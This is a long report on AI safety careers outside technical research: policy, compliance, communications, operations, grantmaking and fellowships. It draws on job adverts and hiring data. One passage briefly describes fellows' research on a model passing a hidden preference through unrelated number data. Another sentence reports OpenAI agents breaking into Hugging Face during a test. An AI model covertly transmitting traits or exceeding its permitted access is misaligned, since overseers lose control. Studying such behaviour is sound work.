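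Another research scientist post, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* from August 2026, involves leading a team that updates the company's safety rules, the Frontier Safety Framework. The team first works out how much harm a model could do without safeguards, which helps Google set the thresholds in the framework. It then works with the people who build the safeguards to judge whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough for Google to continue developing the model or to release it. The team's leader also writes the public safety reports and represents the risk assessment programme when Google decides whether to launch a model.

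Google DeepMind accepted a PhD in economics or philosophy for this job, or equivalent practical experience. But it also required three years of research on frontier AI safety or governance, so an economist new to the field would not qualify.

Other staff apply the company's rules to individual projects. Google DeepMind's *Emerging Impacts Manager, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind* reviews a project's likely effects on society, consults outside experts and presents the findings to an internal responsibility and safety council. The job required five years' experience and paid $212,000–231,000. The *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind* (2026) had nearly the same duties but required eight years and paid $252,000–275,000. The text of that advertisement still used the earlier title, Emerging Impacts Manager.

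In 2024, Google DeepMind had a similar post for someone to run its AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks. This person would be the council's first operational hire and would help decide how it worked. Jobs like this give a non-researcher unusual influence, but they are one-off openings.

It matters who these reviewers report to. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they also worried about losing access.

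The Emerging Impacts jobs probably moved too, since Google had advertised one under "Responsible Development and Innovation", but neither report names the jobs affected. Lab reviewers already work for people who want to release models, but in global affairs they would work for people who have to defend those models in public and who may be less keen to have a problem written down.

The team is also nine times as large as McAleese's estimate of Google DeepMind's non-technical safety staff, probably because much of the team's work falls outside his definition.

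### Dealing with governments

Google DeepMind's *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* (2026) describes a job negotiating technical standards with international bodies such as ISO and setting up the procedures by which governments test Google's models, including classified tests. The manager also develops the company's position on who should be allowed to audit its models and how much access auditors should have, and works out what each new standard requires Google's engineers to do before a launch.

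The following month, Google DeepMind advertised a job with almost identical duties, *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind*. It required seven years' experience instead of ten, and paid $188,000–205,000 instead of $228,000–248,000. Google may have wanted a second, more junior person, or it may have lowered its requirements because it could not fill the first job.

Some government-facing jobs have less to do with safety. Google DeepMind's *GenAI Technical Engagement Lead, DeepMind* prepares responses to new regulation on subjects such as copyright and training data, as well as safety. These responses must fit Google's plans for developing and releasing future models, and the lead must also measure how well the company's advocacy campaigns work. Anyone who wants a policy job at a lab to reduce risks from AI may want to ask in the interview how often they would be arguing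 for stricter rules.

A lab's public position can serve both safety and its own interests. Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid labs from lying about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It also wants such rules to apply only to the largest developers and to remain flexible and light.

The officials on the other side of these discussions need many of the same skills. In August 2026, Effective Altruism's Opportunities Board listed a post in the safety unit of the European AI Office. An official there may have to judge whether a lab's explanation is good enough. The UK AI Security Institute also hires many policy staff, though both it and the AI Office pay much less than the labs.

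### What employers ask for

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found "close to zero" public information about what governance organisations need. In a 2023 post, the most comprehensive source Zurek could find, Sam Clarke reported that non-profits, think tanks and labs needed researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda, and that some lab teams wanted people to help put policies into practice. Zurek also refers to newer, unpublished data suggesting a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both technology and policy.

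MATS Research did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so job advertisements are the best current evidence, though they are better evidence about labs than about think tanks. The table compares seven jobs advertised in 2026, with base pay where the employer gave it.

| Employer and post | Experience | Technical understanding | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, strategy research | 5 years in governance, policy, strategy or a technical field | Knowledge of the field required; expertise preferred | – |
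| Google DeepMind, safety framework | PhD or equivalent; 3 years of safety or governance research | Needed to model risks | $207,000–300,000 |
| Google DeepMind, project reviews | 8 years in AI ethics and safety | Experience with models preferred | $252,000–275,000 |
| Google DeepMind, standards | 10 years in policy, communications or government affairs, 3 of them on AI or other new technology | 2 years of explaining technology to policymakers, or policy to researchers | $228,000–248,000 |
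| Google DeepMind, technical engagement | 8 years in technical or policy jobs | Experience with how companies build and test models required | $277,000–308,000 |
| Anthropic, compliance | Has built or run a compliance programme; 8 years preferred | Familiarity preferred | €200,000–255,000 |
| Anthropic, US regulation | Qualified US lawyer; 8–12 years preferred | Familiarity preferred | $335,000–385,000 |

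None of these is an entry-level job. The safety framework post requires the fewest years of experience, but on top of a PhD or its equivalent. Google pays its policy staff about as much as its safety and alignment engineers, or more, but expects most of the policy staff to have more years of experience.

Technical understanding is useful in all seven jobs, but few require candidates to have built anything. Anthropic's compliance officer can come from a bank or a medical device maker, and the company says that familiarity with AI "even from a non-technical background" is an advantage. The standards manager must be able to explain test results to officials and regulatory requirements to engineers.

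Clear writing matters more in policy and strategy jobs than in most technical jobs because written work is often the main output. The people MATS interviewed said that governance work is largely explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. An official with ten minutes to read a memo on model evaluations needs to know what could go wrong and what the department can do about it, but a researcher used to writing for other researchers may spend the first page on how the evaluation works.

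MATS also heard that social skills often distinguished successful candidates from good analysts who struggled. Candidates need to be able to build relationships with people who disagree with them, compromise, and keep going when the process is frustrating. For example, a lab's negotiator might want every serious incident reported within a day, while a rival lab wants a month and officials suggest two weeks. If the negotiator rejects two weeks, there may be no agreement at all.

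### Why reading about government is not enough

The largest gap MATS found in governance candidates was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many people with strong technical skills did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what regulators can do. They could learn much of this from books, but would find it harder to learn that way when to raise a proposal, how to win support from both parties or how to get a document through a bureaucracy.

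For example, an analyst may propose that an agency collect reports of dangerous AI incidents. The analyst can learn from reading the law whether the agency has the power to do so, but not that the agency's lawyers are overworked, that a senator's aide has been looking for a bill on this subject, or that nobody will act on the proposal until after an election. People in government tell these things to colleagues they trust and seldom write them down.

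Contacts are even harder to get by reading. Google preferred candidates for both of its standards jobs to have a "high-trust network" that included senior officials in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Someone with five years in a ministry may already have part of such a network, while an equally clever outsider would have to start by asking strangers for meetings.

One grantmaker who spoke to Zurek was more sceptical about the value of experience, at least in political advocacy. The grantmaker argued that policy work gives such slow and weak feedback that even full-time advocates learn little about which of their actions helped, and often disagree about it. The grantmaker, who had started young, was defending the hiring of young grantmakers with little advocacy experience.

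I think both views are partly right. Someone can learn from years in government how to get a rule adopted without learning whether it will prevent a disaster. Government experience is therefore most valuable in jobs that involve negotiating with officials or drafting rules they can use. It may matter less than analytical skill for researchers studying which rules would work, though they still have to avoid recommending something no government could do.

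### Location, citizenship and degrees

People with the right skills may still be ineligible for a job or unable to move for it. Zurek notes that people working on American policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and that those working on EU policy may have to live in Brussels. Labs also hire for particular locations. Google DeepMind strongly preferred London for its strategy researcher. Anthropic expects its compliance officer to be in Dublin, and its US regulatory lawyer to be in San Francisco or New York, at least three days a week.

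Citizenship and security clearance matter most in government jobs, such as those at the AI Office and the UK institute. Google did not list clearance as a requirement for its standards jobs, but someone who arranges classified tests would presumably need it at some point. Anthropic sponsors visas, but warns that it can't successfully sponsor every role and candidate.

A job that looks open to hundreds of people may have only a few dozen possible candidates, because each requirement shrinks the pool. If 200 people had the skills for a post in Washington, 40% of them were willing to live there and 60% of those had the right citizenship, 48 would remain. If half of those had the required law or policy degree, 24 would remain. These percentages are invented, and in practice the requirements overlap, since people who already live in Washington are more likely to be American.

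Degrees are a smaller obstacle at the labs than in some government posts. Except for the legal jobs, the posts in the table are open to people with practical experience in place of a degree. For example, someone with ten years in a regulator's office and no degree could apply for the standards job, but a new graduate with a master's in public policy could not.

### Have new laws created jobs at the labs?

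Anthropic's advert for an *AI Compliance Officer* gives new regulation as the reason for the job. As rules for frontier AI develop around the world, the company says it "needs a dedicated owner" for the programme that puts them into practice. The advert names the EU AI Act and refers more generally to laws in US states, Britain and Asia. It mentions California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, only under useful experience.

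The compliance officer turns each legal duty into a specific check, regularly tests that the checks work, and keeps the documents a regulator might ask for. The job also involves "second-line" controls, which are checks by people outside the team that does the work. The officer reports to the head of integrity and compliance, presents results to the board, and will build a small team as the programme grows. Anthropic was still advertising the job on 12 August 2026.

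Anthropic probably also created its *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US* role because of the new laws, although it does not say so as directly. The lawyer is responsible for published safety frameworks, documents about models and incident reports. Anthropic listed experience with SB 53, Colorado's AI law and the EU AI Act as relevant. It did not list New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, but the lawyer will presumably handle that too, since the job covers all state laws on AI.

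The evidence from the other labs is weaker. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* leads legal work on the AI Act and on British and European online safety and platform laws, so OpenAI might have needed this lawyer even without any new AI law. In June 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for a lawyer on AI regulation, at $316,000–383,000 depending on the role's pay band. The work includes helping Google prepare its responses to regulation. Google DeepMind also advertised for standards managers, who have to turn new regulations into launch procedures, but Google did not name a particular law in either advertisement.

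Laws can also create work without creating new jobs. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its plan for complying with the law. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Existing staff presumably wrote most of the plan. Labs also can't avoid compliance work in the EU by refusing to sign its voluntary Code of Practice. METR explains that a company that declines, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

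So far, only a handful of job postings clearly mention these laws, all of them senior and most for lawyers or compliance specialists. Unlike most jobs at a lab, these may suit someone with ten years in banking regulation better than someone who has done an AI safety fellowship. Less senior jobs may follow if Anthropic gives its compliance officer the small team it has in mind.

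## What jobs are there for communicators, operations staff and other non-researchers?

Labs employ compliance officers to explain their work to regulators, and communicators to explain it to everyone else. They have hired communicators quickly. Anthropic's communications and brand team tripled in 2025 to about 80 people, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which made it twice the size of the company's technical safety staff on McAleese's count. The team was advertising only eight open roles in November 2025.

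OpenAI had eight people in communications when it launched ChatGPT and more than 50 by August 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024). The team is probably larger now, since the company has grown a great deal. Google DeepMind and Epoch AI describe their communications work in job advertisements but give no staff numbers.

Companies are hiring communicators partly because Americans have become more wary of AI. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists*, cites a Pew survey in which 50% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Companies want people who can change that, and they pay well above the $107,000 the average American communications director earns.

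### Which communications jobs concern safety?

Some of these jobs are plainly about safety. Anthropic's *Communications Manager, Safeguards* explains to ordinary users how the company tries to prevent misuse of its models. Anthropic's *Communications Manager, Research* publicises papers on alignment, interpretability and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account), and finds journalists to write about them. The job also covers research on model training, which may have little to do with safety.

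Other communications jobs promote products. Anthropic wanted its Head of Product Communications to run product launches and win over business customers, software developers and keen individual users. The advertisement for Anthropic's *Strategy and Messaging Communications Lead, Narrative* mentions advancing AI safety, but the stories this person writes should also "drive adoption of Claude" and improve the company's reputation.

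Google DeepMind has a separate team for society, safety and responsibility. Its *Society, Safety & Responsibility* advertisement is for a writer who turns safety tests and policy positions into blog posts, speeches and newspaper articles. The team also looks after the company's reputation, as its stated purpose includes "cementing trust and confidence in Google DeepMind". An honest account of a worrying test result might reduce that trust, at least at first.

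Informing the public doesn't always conflict with promoting the lab. When Anthropic discovered that a foreign government had used Claude for an automated cyberattack, its communications team published a blog post about it. Axios remarked that most public relations teams would have buried the story. But Anthropic sells Claude as the responsible choice, so candour also helped its brand. Applicants who care mainly about public understanding could ask a lab for an example of something it published that hurt its business.

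The table lists seven communications posts that labs advertised, mostly in 2026. The executive writer's details come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Lists Executive Communications Writer Role With Salary Up to $345,000* (2026), and the pay for the head of product communications comes from Angelo.

| Employer and post | Main subject | Experience required | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, safety writer | Safety, ethics, policy | 5 years in policy communications, technical writing or journalism | $134,000–196,000 |
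| Google DeepMind, safety senior manager | Safety, policy, reputation | 8 years in communications, public affairs or media relations | – |
| Google DeepMind, post-AGI research | Society after AGI | 7 years of speech writing for executives | – |
| Anthropic, Anthropic Institute | AI's effects on society; severe risks | 10 years in communications | $255,000–320,000 |
| Anthropic, executive writer | Leaders' public statements | 8 years in executive communications | $295,000–345,000 |
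| Anthropic, narrative lead | Products, policy, reputation | Strategic communications; no set number of years | $255,000 |
| Anthropic, head of product communications | Products | – | Up to $400,000 |

None of these jobs is for beginners. Of those that set a minimum number of years of experience, the safety writer job requires the fewest. The writer doesn't need to be an engineer but must understand research papers. At Google DeepMind, the writer's pay starts $40,000 below that of a safety engineer with three years' experience.

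A few of the posts are closely tied to one person. Google DeepMind's *Senior Manager, Society, Safety & Responsibility Communications* covers a parental leave and ends in June 2027. Google DeepMind's *Communications Lead, Post AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026) writes speeches for the company's Chief AGI Scientist. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) advertised for someone to handle communications for Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads the Anthropic Institute, and to build his "personal brand platform".

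The institute also has work for people from outside computer science. One of its teams studies how AI affects jobs and the economy, and another studies how millions of people use Claude, according to Anthropic. Economists and other social scientists are obvious candidates for both, though the advertisement does not give the researchers' backgrounds.

Labs seem willing to hire communicators from other industries, even for the top jobs. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's first communications hire and now its chief communications officer, came from the payments company Stripe and the investment firm Thrive Capital. In November 2026, OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's president, to lead its communications. The job had been vacant for ten months, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026). *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin,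 2026) reports that Hazelbaker had turned it down in the spring. A rich company may therefore leave a job vacant for months because it is waiting for a particular person, rather than because it has no other candidates.

### Communications at non-profits

Non-profits ask for outreach skills more often than other employers on the 80,000 Hours job board. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, advertised one such job in *Communications Lead (Research Translation)* and has since filled it. The job is to turn technical work into explainers, FAQs and short briefs, and to make sure their claims are accurate.

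Epoch AI wanted its first video producer to edit videos and help decide how the organisation presents itself on social media. It also wanted a head of design to manage its designers and make complicated research easy for policymakers to use. Someone in these jobs can shape a whole programme, but may have no colleague who knows how to do the same work.

Non-profits don't sell AI products, so their communicators are freer to discuss the dangers of AI, though they still have to consider donors and their employer's reputation for accuracy. Advocates try to get the public or legislators to act, so their work is closer to political campaigning than to science writing. lukeprog lists strategic communications among the areas where Coefficient Giving wants to work out what to fund, so non-profits may soon have more communications jobs.

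### Two kinds of operations work

Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* divides operations into "hard" and "soft". Employers can usually hire from outside the field for hard operations, such as finance and law. Soft operations, such as managing programmes and talent, usually require some understanding of AI safety, so employers tend to look for people already in the field.

An accountant can do a safety organisation's accounts without having a view on the risks from AI. The accounting rules are much the same as at a hospital charity, and an auditor can check the result. The employer can also judge candidates by their qualifications and previous jobs.

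The manager of a research fellowship has to make decisions that no general rule covers. If a mentor leaves halfway through and two fellows need a new one, for example, the manager has to know which other researchers work on similar problems, who is good with beginners and whether one of the projects is still worth finishing. A manager from a university graduate programme would know how to handle the fellows' contracts and complaints, but might have to ask a researcher about everything else.

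Epoch AI's *Talent Scout* listing shows how an employer can value this knowledge above professional experience. In summer 2026, Epoch AI offered $130,000–175,000 for someone to find and approach possible recruits. It wanted a person who knew enough about AI research to talk credibly with technical candidates and tell which were worth pursuing. Recruiting experience was a strong advantage but not required.

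Whether a job requires familiarity with AI safety depends as much on the employer's size as on the type of work. Zurek's rule of thumb is that almost every operations job at a small organisation requires some, while large organisations have many that don't. A ten-person group doesn't have enough accounting work for a full-time accountant, so it will probably pay an outside firm to do its accounts and hire one generalist for everything else, including the work that requires knowledge of the field. The finance and legal jobs most open to outsiders are therefore mainly at labs and other large employers.

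### Why heads of operations are hard to find

Senior operations staff, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff, are especially scarce, according to Zurek, who drew on unpublished data and five interviews with people who do this work. Employers want someone who is both experienced and committed to reducing the risks from AI, but most candidates are only one or the other. Five interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, though Kairos and Constellation reported similar trouble with non-research posts.

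The field is young, so few people have spent ten years running organisations in it. People with that experience from elsewhere may have to take a pay cut, learn a new subject and persuade an employer that their interest is genuine. Zurek also argues that AI safety gives managers less status than researchers, the reverse of what happens in most companies and public offices. Someone who could either lead an organisation or do technical research may get more recognition and take less risk as a researcher.

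When nobody suitable applies for a management job, a researcher may take it on out of a sense of duty and stop doing research. Outsiders don't see that loss, because the post is filled and the organisation is working.

An empty operations post can also delay other hiring. For example, a non-profit might have money for four more researchers, each of whom takes 60 hours of administration to hire, such as sorting applications, arranging interviews and drawing up a contract. If the director can spare five hours a week for this, each hire takes 12 weeks. A head of operations with 20 hours a week could complete one every three weeks, but hiring that person would first take 60 hours of the director's time. This example leaves out notice periods and assumes that the organisation hires one person at a time.

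| Situation | When the four researchers arrive | Combined wait |
|---|---|---|
| Head of operations already there | Weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 30 weeks |
| Director hires a head first | Weeks 15, 18, 21 and 24 | 78 weeks |
| Director hires a head after one failed search | Weeks 27, 30, 33 and 36 | 126 weeks |
| Director never hires a head | Weeks 12, 24, 36 and 48 | 120 weeks |

The organisation does 90 fewer weeks of research without a head of operations than it would with one from the start. The director should therefore look for one first if the search is likely to succeed. But a single failed search cancels the whole benefit for these four hires, so a director who has heard that such people are hard to find may reasonably keep doing the administration. The organisation then faces the same problem the next time it wants to grow.

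These numbers are invented. Faster administration would help less at an organisation that lacks senior researchers to supervise new staff, though a head of operations might still free several hours of the director's week for supervision.

A small organisation choosing between an experienced outsider and a committed junior might do better with the outsider. Its staff all work on AI safety and can teach a newcomer about it, but probably none of them can teach a junior how to run payroll, negotiate a lease or dismiss someone fairly. The main risk is that the outsider helps set priorities before understanding them. The director can reduce this risk by keeping control of priorities for the first few months.

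### Field-building

Field-builders bring people, money and organisations into AI safety. They run fellowships, advise people on careers, match candidates with employers and help donors choose where to give. Much of this is operations work, but it involves more strategy than most operations jobs. For example, someone who designs a course in 2026 has to guess which skills employers will want in 2027.

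Zurek says even a junior field-builder needs a deep understanding of extreme risks, a wide network and good judgement about strategy. Organisers of university AI safety groups have some of this, but most want to become researchers. They usually study computer science or a similar subject, and research jobs tend to pay more.

There are few field-building jobs, partly because a small team can reach a lot of people. Kairos, which supports university groups, had only three employees until spring 2026. An organisation like that may affect hundreds of careers but have room for only one or two new staff a year.

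### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which projects a foundation should pay for. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026), who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. Hazell spent 20 minutes on this estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raises the total to perhaps 70 to 90.

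Hazell expected these grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or roughly $17–33 million each. Part of their work is assessing incoming proposals. A grantmaker reads the plan, questions the applicant and may suggest a bigger budget, a different hire or a condition on the second year's funding. They must then persuade senior colleagues to approve the grant.

Active grantmaking starts without a proposal. The grantmaker looks for something important that nobody is doing, works out what kind of organisation could do it, and tries to recruit a founder. Hazell spent about a third of the time on other tasks, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos and training colleagues.

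A reader of lukeprog's recruitment post doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. The reader extended McAleese's figures to about 1,400 safety workers, assumed there were 50 grantmakers, and calculated that each grantmaker had only 28 workers to cover, or about three organisations if the average organisation has ten people. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

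A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the more useful comparison was with the number of people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. The reader was not convinced, and suggested that if so much money was available, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

The shortage of grantmakers seems real, at least at Coefficient Giving, which closed a programme that invited proposals on AI governance, partly to give staff more time for active grantmaking. Hazell also regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to study them. Still, Hazell estimates that doubling the world's grantmaking staff would create only 30 to 60 jobs, so applicants may find very few openings.

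### Do grantmakers need experience?

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says grantmakers need expertise in the subject, an eye for talent and strategic judgement. According to Zurek, 80,000 Hours has also suggested first becoming an excellent generalist in a field, perhaps by working up to management at an AI lab.

Hazell's first full-time AI safety job was at Coefficient Giving, straight after graduate school. According to lukeprog, Hazell and three colleagues joined the same team during or just after their studies and directed large sums within 18 months. But specialist posts, such as those for experts on China or information security, require several years of work experience.

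Hazell explained that grantmakers don't have to be senior, but that senior people are harder to find. Scott Alexander had earlier got the impression from Hazell that the job required fairly senior people. Hazell had also met many bright, well-meaning applicants who lacked other qualities the job needs, such as good judgement about people. This makes age a poor guide to suitability, but it also leaves applicants unsure what standard they have to meet.

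Alexander also questioned why Coefficient Giving needed scarce full-time staff to find organisations to fund. Alexander could name five that could each put another $10 million to good use, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars.

lukeprog answered that some organisations want money from other funders, some would spend more on projects below Coefficient Giving's standard, and others are waiting for someone to review them. Most of the new grantmakers' time would go on strategy and active grantmaking, which takes much longer than answering applications.

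How much experience a grantmaker needs depends on which part of the job they will do. A capable graduate can check whether a well-known organisation is ready to grow, particularly with a manager to consult. Recruiting a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet probably takes more contacts and a better sense of who can run one. Experience may therefore matter more as Coefficient Giving does more active grantmaking, although its young hires are evidence that some people learn quickly.

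### Are there suitable people outside the field?

Zurek claimed there are "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. The nearest group Zurek could think of was community organisers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. A reader asked whether Zurek meant that no such people existed, or that they existed but could not move into AI safety.

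Zurek replied that field-builders exist but are hard to find. An employer looking for programmers can go to places where programmers from many industries meet, but field-builders have no such community. Searching LinkedIn doesn't help much, because few of them have "field-building" in their job title.

Another reader found this astounding. Environmental, labour, health, religious and voter registration movements have been building organisations and recruiting supporters for decades. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group founded more than 130 years ago, has chapters in every state and about four million members. The reader thought that tens of thousands of people did this work, many of them on LinkedIn, and that AI safety employers might be looking in the wrong places. The reader added that employers who were happy with the people they already knew should say so and not claim that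 nobody else existed.

The reader is more convincing on whether such people exist and whether employers can find them, since a recruiter can search for union organisers, chapter directors or volunteer coordinators without using the word "field-building". Zurek is more convincing on what they would still have to learn. Someone who has opened twenty Sierra Club chapters probably knows more about starting university groups than most people in AI safety, but may not know which research a fellowship should teach or which employers will hire its graduates.

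An organisation could split the work between an experienced organiser, who runs events and local groups, and a colleague from the field, who chooses the mentors and the curriculum. This suits a larger organisation better than one that can afford only one field-builder.

Evidence from grantmaking on how well outsiders do is mixed. lukeprog says that much of Coefficient Giving's success in creating new organisations came from finding founders outside its usual networks. But a grantmaker told Zurek that experienced people from outside the community did not always work out as grantmakers, and that a committed young person was usually a better choice. The two jobs differ, since a founder builds one organisation and a grantmaker compares many. Neither source gives numbers, and an employer that rarely approaches outsiders will have little evidence of its own.

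## How do people with little experience or no technical background get in?

Few advertised jobs are open to beginners, so newcomers usually need a fellowship, a personal contact or both. Eight AI safety organisations had 69 open roles between them on 17 June 2026, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026). Only 6% of the roles were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title, such as Director, Principal or Chief of Staff.

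### How many openings are for beginners?

The roles in the snapshot came directly from the organisations' hiring systems. A role counted as open to beginners if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its description set a minimum of two years' experience or less. By that rule, about four of the 69 roles were for beginners and 32 were senior. Most of the other 33 had titles that didn't indicate seniority.

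Some of those 33 roles may be open to beginners in practice. An organisation might advertise for a "Research Engineer", set no minimum experience and gladly hire someone a year out of university, but the role would not count as open to beginners. If a third of the 33 were like this, the beginners' share would be 22% instead of 6%. Only 11 of the 69 roles stated a minimum, and the median minimum was four years.

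The sample is also small enough that one more junior role would have raised the 6% to 7%, and it leaves out every organisation whose hiring system has no machine-readable feed. AIS Hiring Snapshot kept Anthropic's list separate because most of Anthropic's jobs are not about safety. That list had nearly the same share of junior roles, so the low figure is less likely to be specific to these eight employers.

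AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that beginners' real position is probably worse than the 6% figure suggests, because organisations fill many senior jobs through contacts without advertising them. But organisations also hire juniors without advertising, often straight from a fellowship, and one fellowship advertisement can cover dozens of places, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### What fellows do

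New researchers usually get in through a fellowship. Anthropic's lasts four months and gives each fellow a mentor, a stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing power. Each fellow picks a project idea pitched by a mentor and develops it with that mentor, aiming to publish a paper or something similar.

In one project, fellows studied a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The model wrote lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. This happened only when both models had the same base model.

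After four months of such work, the mentor knows whether the fellow gave up on a failing idea in time and how often they needed help. A CV may list the resulting paper, but an employer can't tell from it which author had the idea or how much of the work the mentor had to fix. For this reason, the employers MATS Research interviewed valued a colleague's recommendation more than publications.

Fellows don't rank the mentor's opinion so highly. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with useful connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The respondents chose to reply and were probably more successful than average. Alumni rarely see what a referee wrote about them, so they may underestimate how much it helped.

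### Competition for places

Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on the author's unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS is somewhat less selective. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) in summer 2026.

MATS first used a language model to reject applicants who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. It then used language models to score the rest, and 804 reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. Zurek found that fellowship organisers are usually very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except to remove obvious mismatches, so MATS seems to rely on AI more than most fellowships do.

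MATS's scoring put people from other fields at a disadvantage. On the track for experimental research, half the score was for research skill, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. MATS multiplied the research part by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the mentors' work, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant who scored 8 out of 10 on everything would therefore total 8 with directly relevant research experience, but 6.4 with experience in a distant field. That is lower than the total for someone with directly relevant experience who scored 7 on everything.

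Other programmes state their requirements more loosely. The Anthropic Fellows Program does not ask for a PhD, published papers or earlier work in machine learning, and has taken physicists and mathematicians. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, a pilot running from September 2026 to February 2027, welcomes social scientists as well as computer scientists and values research ability over credentials (OpenAI, 2026). But it requires references, which are harder to get for someone who has never worked with a researcher.

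Pay varies a good deal between programmes. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, or nearly $17,000 a month, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. MATS paid $5,000 a month for its ten-week programme in autumn 2026. Someone with a family and a well-paid job may be able to afford to join Anthropic's programme but not MATS.

Competition is increasing. SPAR, a research training programme run by the field-building organisation Kairos, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, or more than 8%. Many applicants mentioned recent events, such as when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Kairos thought much of the increase came from weak applications, so a serious applicant's chances have probably fallen less than the totals suggest.

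Applying widely helps. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26% chance of getting at least one place if the outcomes were independent. The real chance is lower, because an application that looks weak to one programme often looks weak to others. But Zurek notes that even similar programmes can have different criteria, and that reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, so one rejection is not strong evidence that someone is unsuitable.

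### How many fellows are there for each new job?

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. McAleese's estimate of 604 technical FTEs, growing at 21% a year, implies about 127 new technical jobs over a year, or one for every 16 to 20 fellows.

This comparison makes the competition look worse than it is. It leaves out jobs that open up when people leave, and McAleese probably missed a lot of staff, especially at the labs. Some people also take a second fellowship, so they are counted twice as fellows but need only one job. The table adjusts for each of these in turn, using rough assumptions.

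| Assumption added | Technical jobs a year | Fellows per job |
|---|---|---|
| None: 604 staff, growing 21% a year | 127 | 16–20 |
| 10% of staff leave each year and employers replace them | 187 | 11–13 |
| The field has 1,000 technical staff, not 604 | 310 | 6–8 |
| One fellow in ten is on a second fellowship | 310 | 6–7 |

The total number of fellows may also include some who do policy research, since Zurek warns that sources often don't define "research". Those fellows would mostly compete for other jobs. Some fellows are presumably students who will go back to their degrees.

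But many of the 310 jobs would go to experienced people who have never been fellows, and fellows from earlier years may still be looking for work. Six or seven fellows per job is therefore not a lower limit. Even with generous allowances, there are several times more fellows than technical jobs.

Of the MATS alumni who finished before 2025, 80% are working in AI safety or security, but they finished when there were far fewer fellows and have had longer to find work. MATS is also one of the best-known programmes, so its alumni probably do better than most. Some created their own jobs, and MATS says that 10% of the pre-2025 alumni co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research.

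MATS will find it hard to keep this up. It now runs three fellowships a year, and if each has about 120 fellows, about 360 people will finish annually. Placing 80% of them in the field would take 288 jobs a year, more than twice the 127 in the simple calculation. Either there are many more jobs than McAleese's figures imply, or recent alumni will do worse than earlier ones.

McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff in the whole of Anthropic in September 2025, but the company's own figures suggest that there are more jobs than that. More than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work on safety at Anthropic full-time. If that share applied to all 200, it would be about 70 people.

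Many fellows also train for longer before they need a job. MATS offers a 6-to-12-month extension, and roughly 80% of fellows who apply for it get it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a residency that lasts up to two years. These programmes give people time to become the independent researchers employers want, but they also mean it takes longer to find out whether the field has room for them.

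There is less evidence about other programmes. Zurek mentions a count across several fellowships that also came to about 80%, but cautions that the true figure for all fellowships could well be lower, particularly for short or remote ones. In a deliberately conservative count, Kairos identified about 80 people who had found full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. Many of its participants are students who run university groups.

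### Ways in for people who are not researchers

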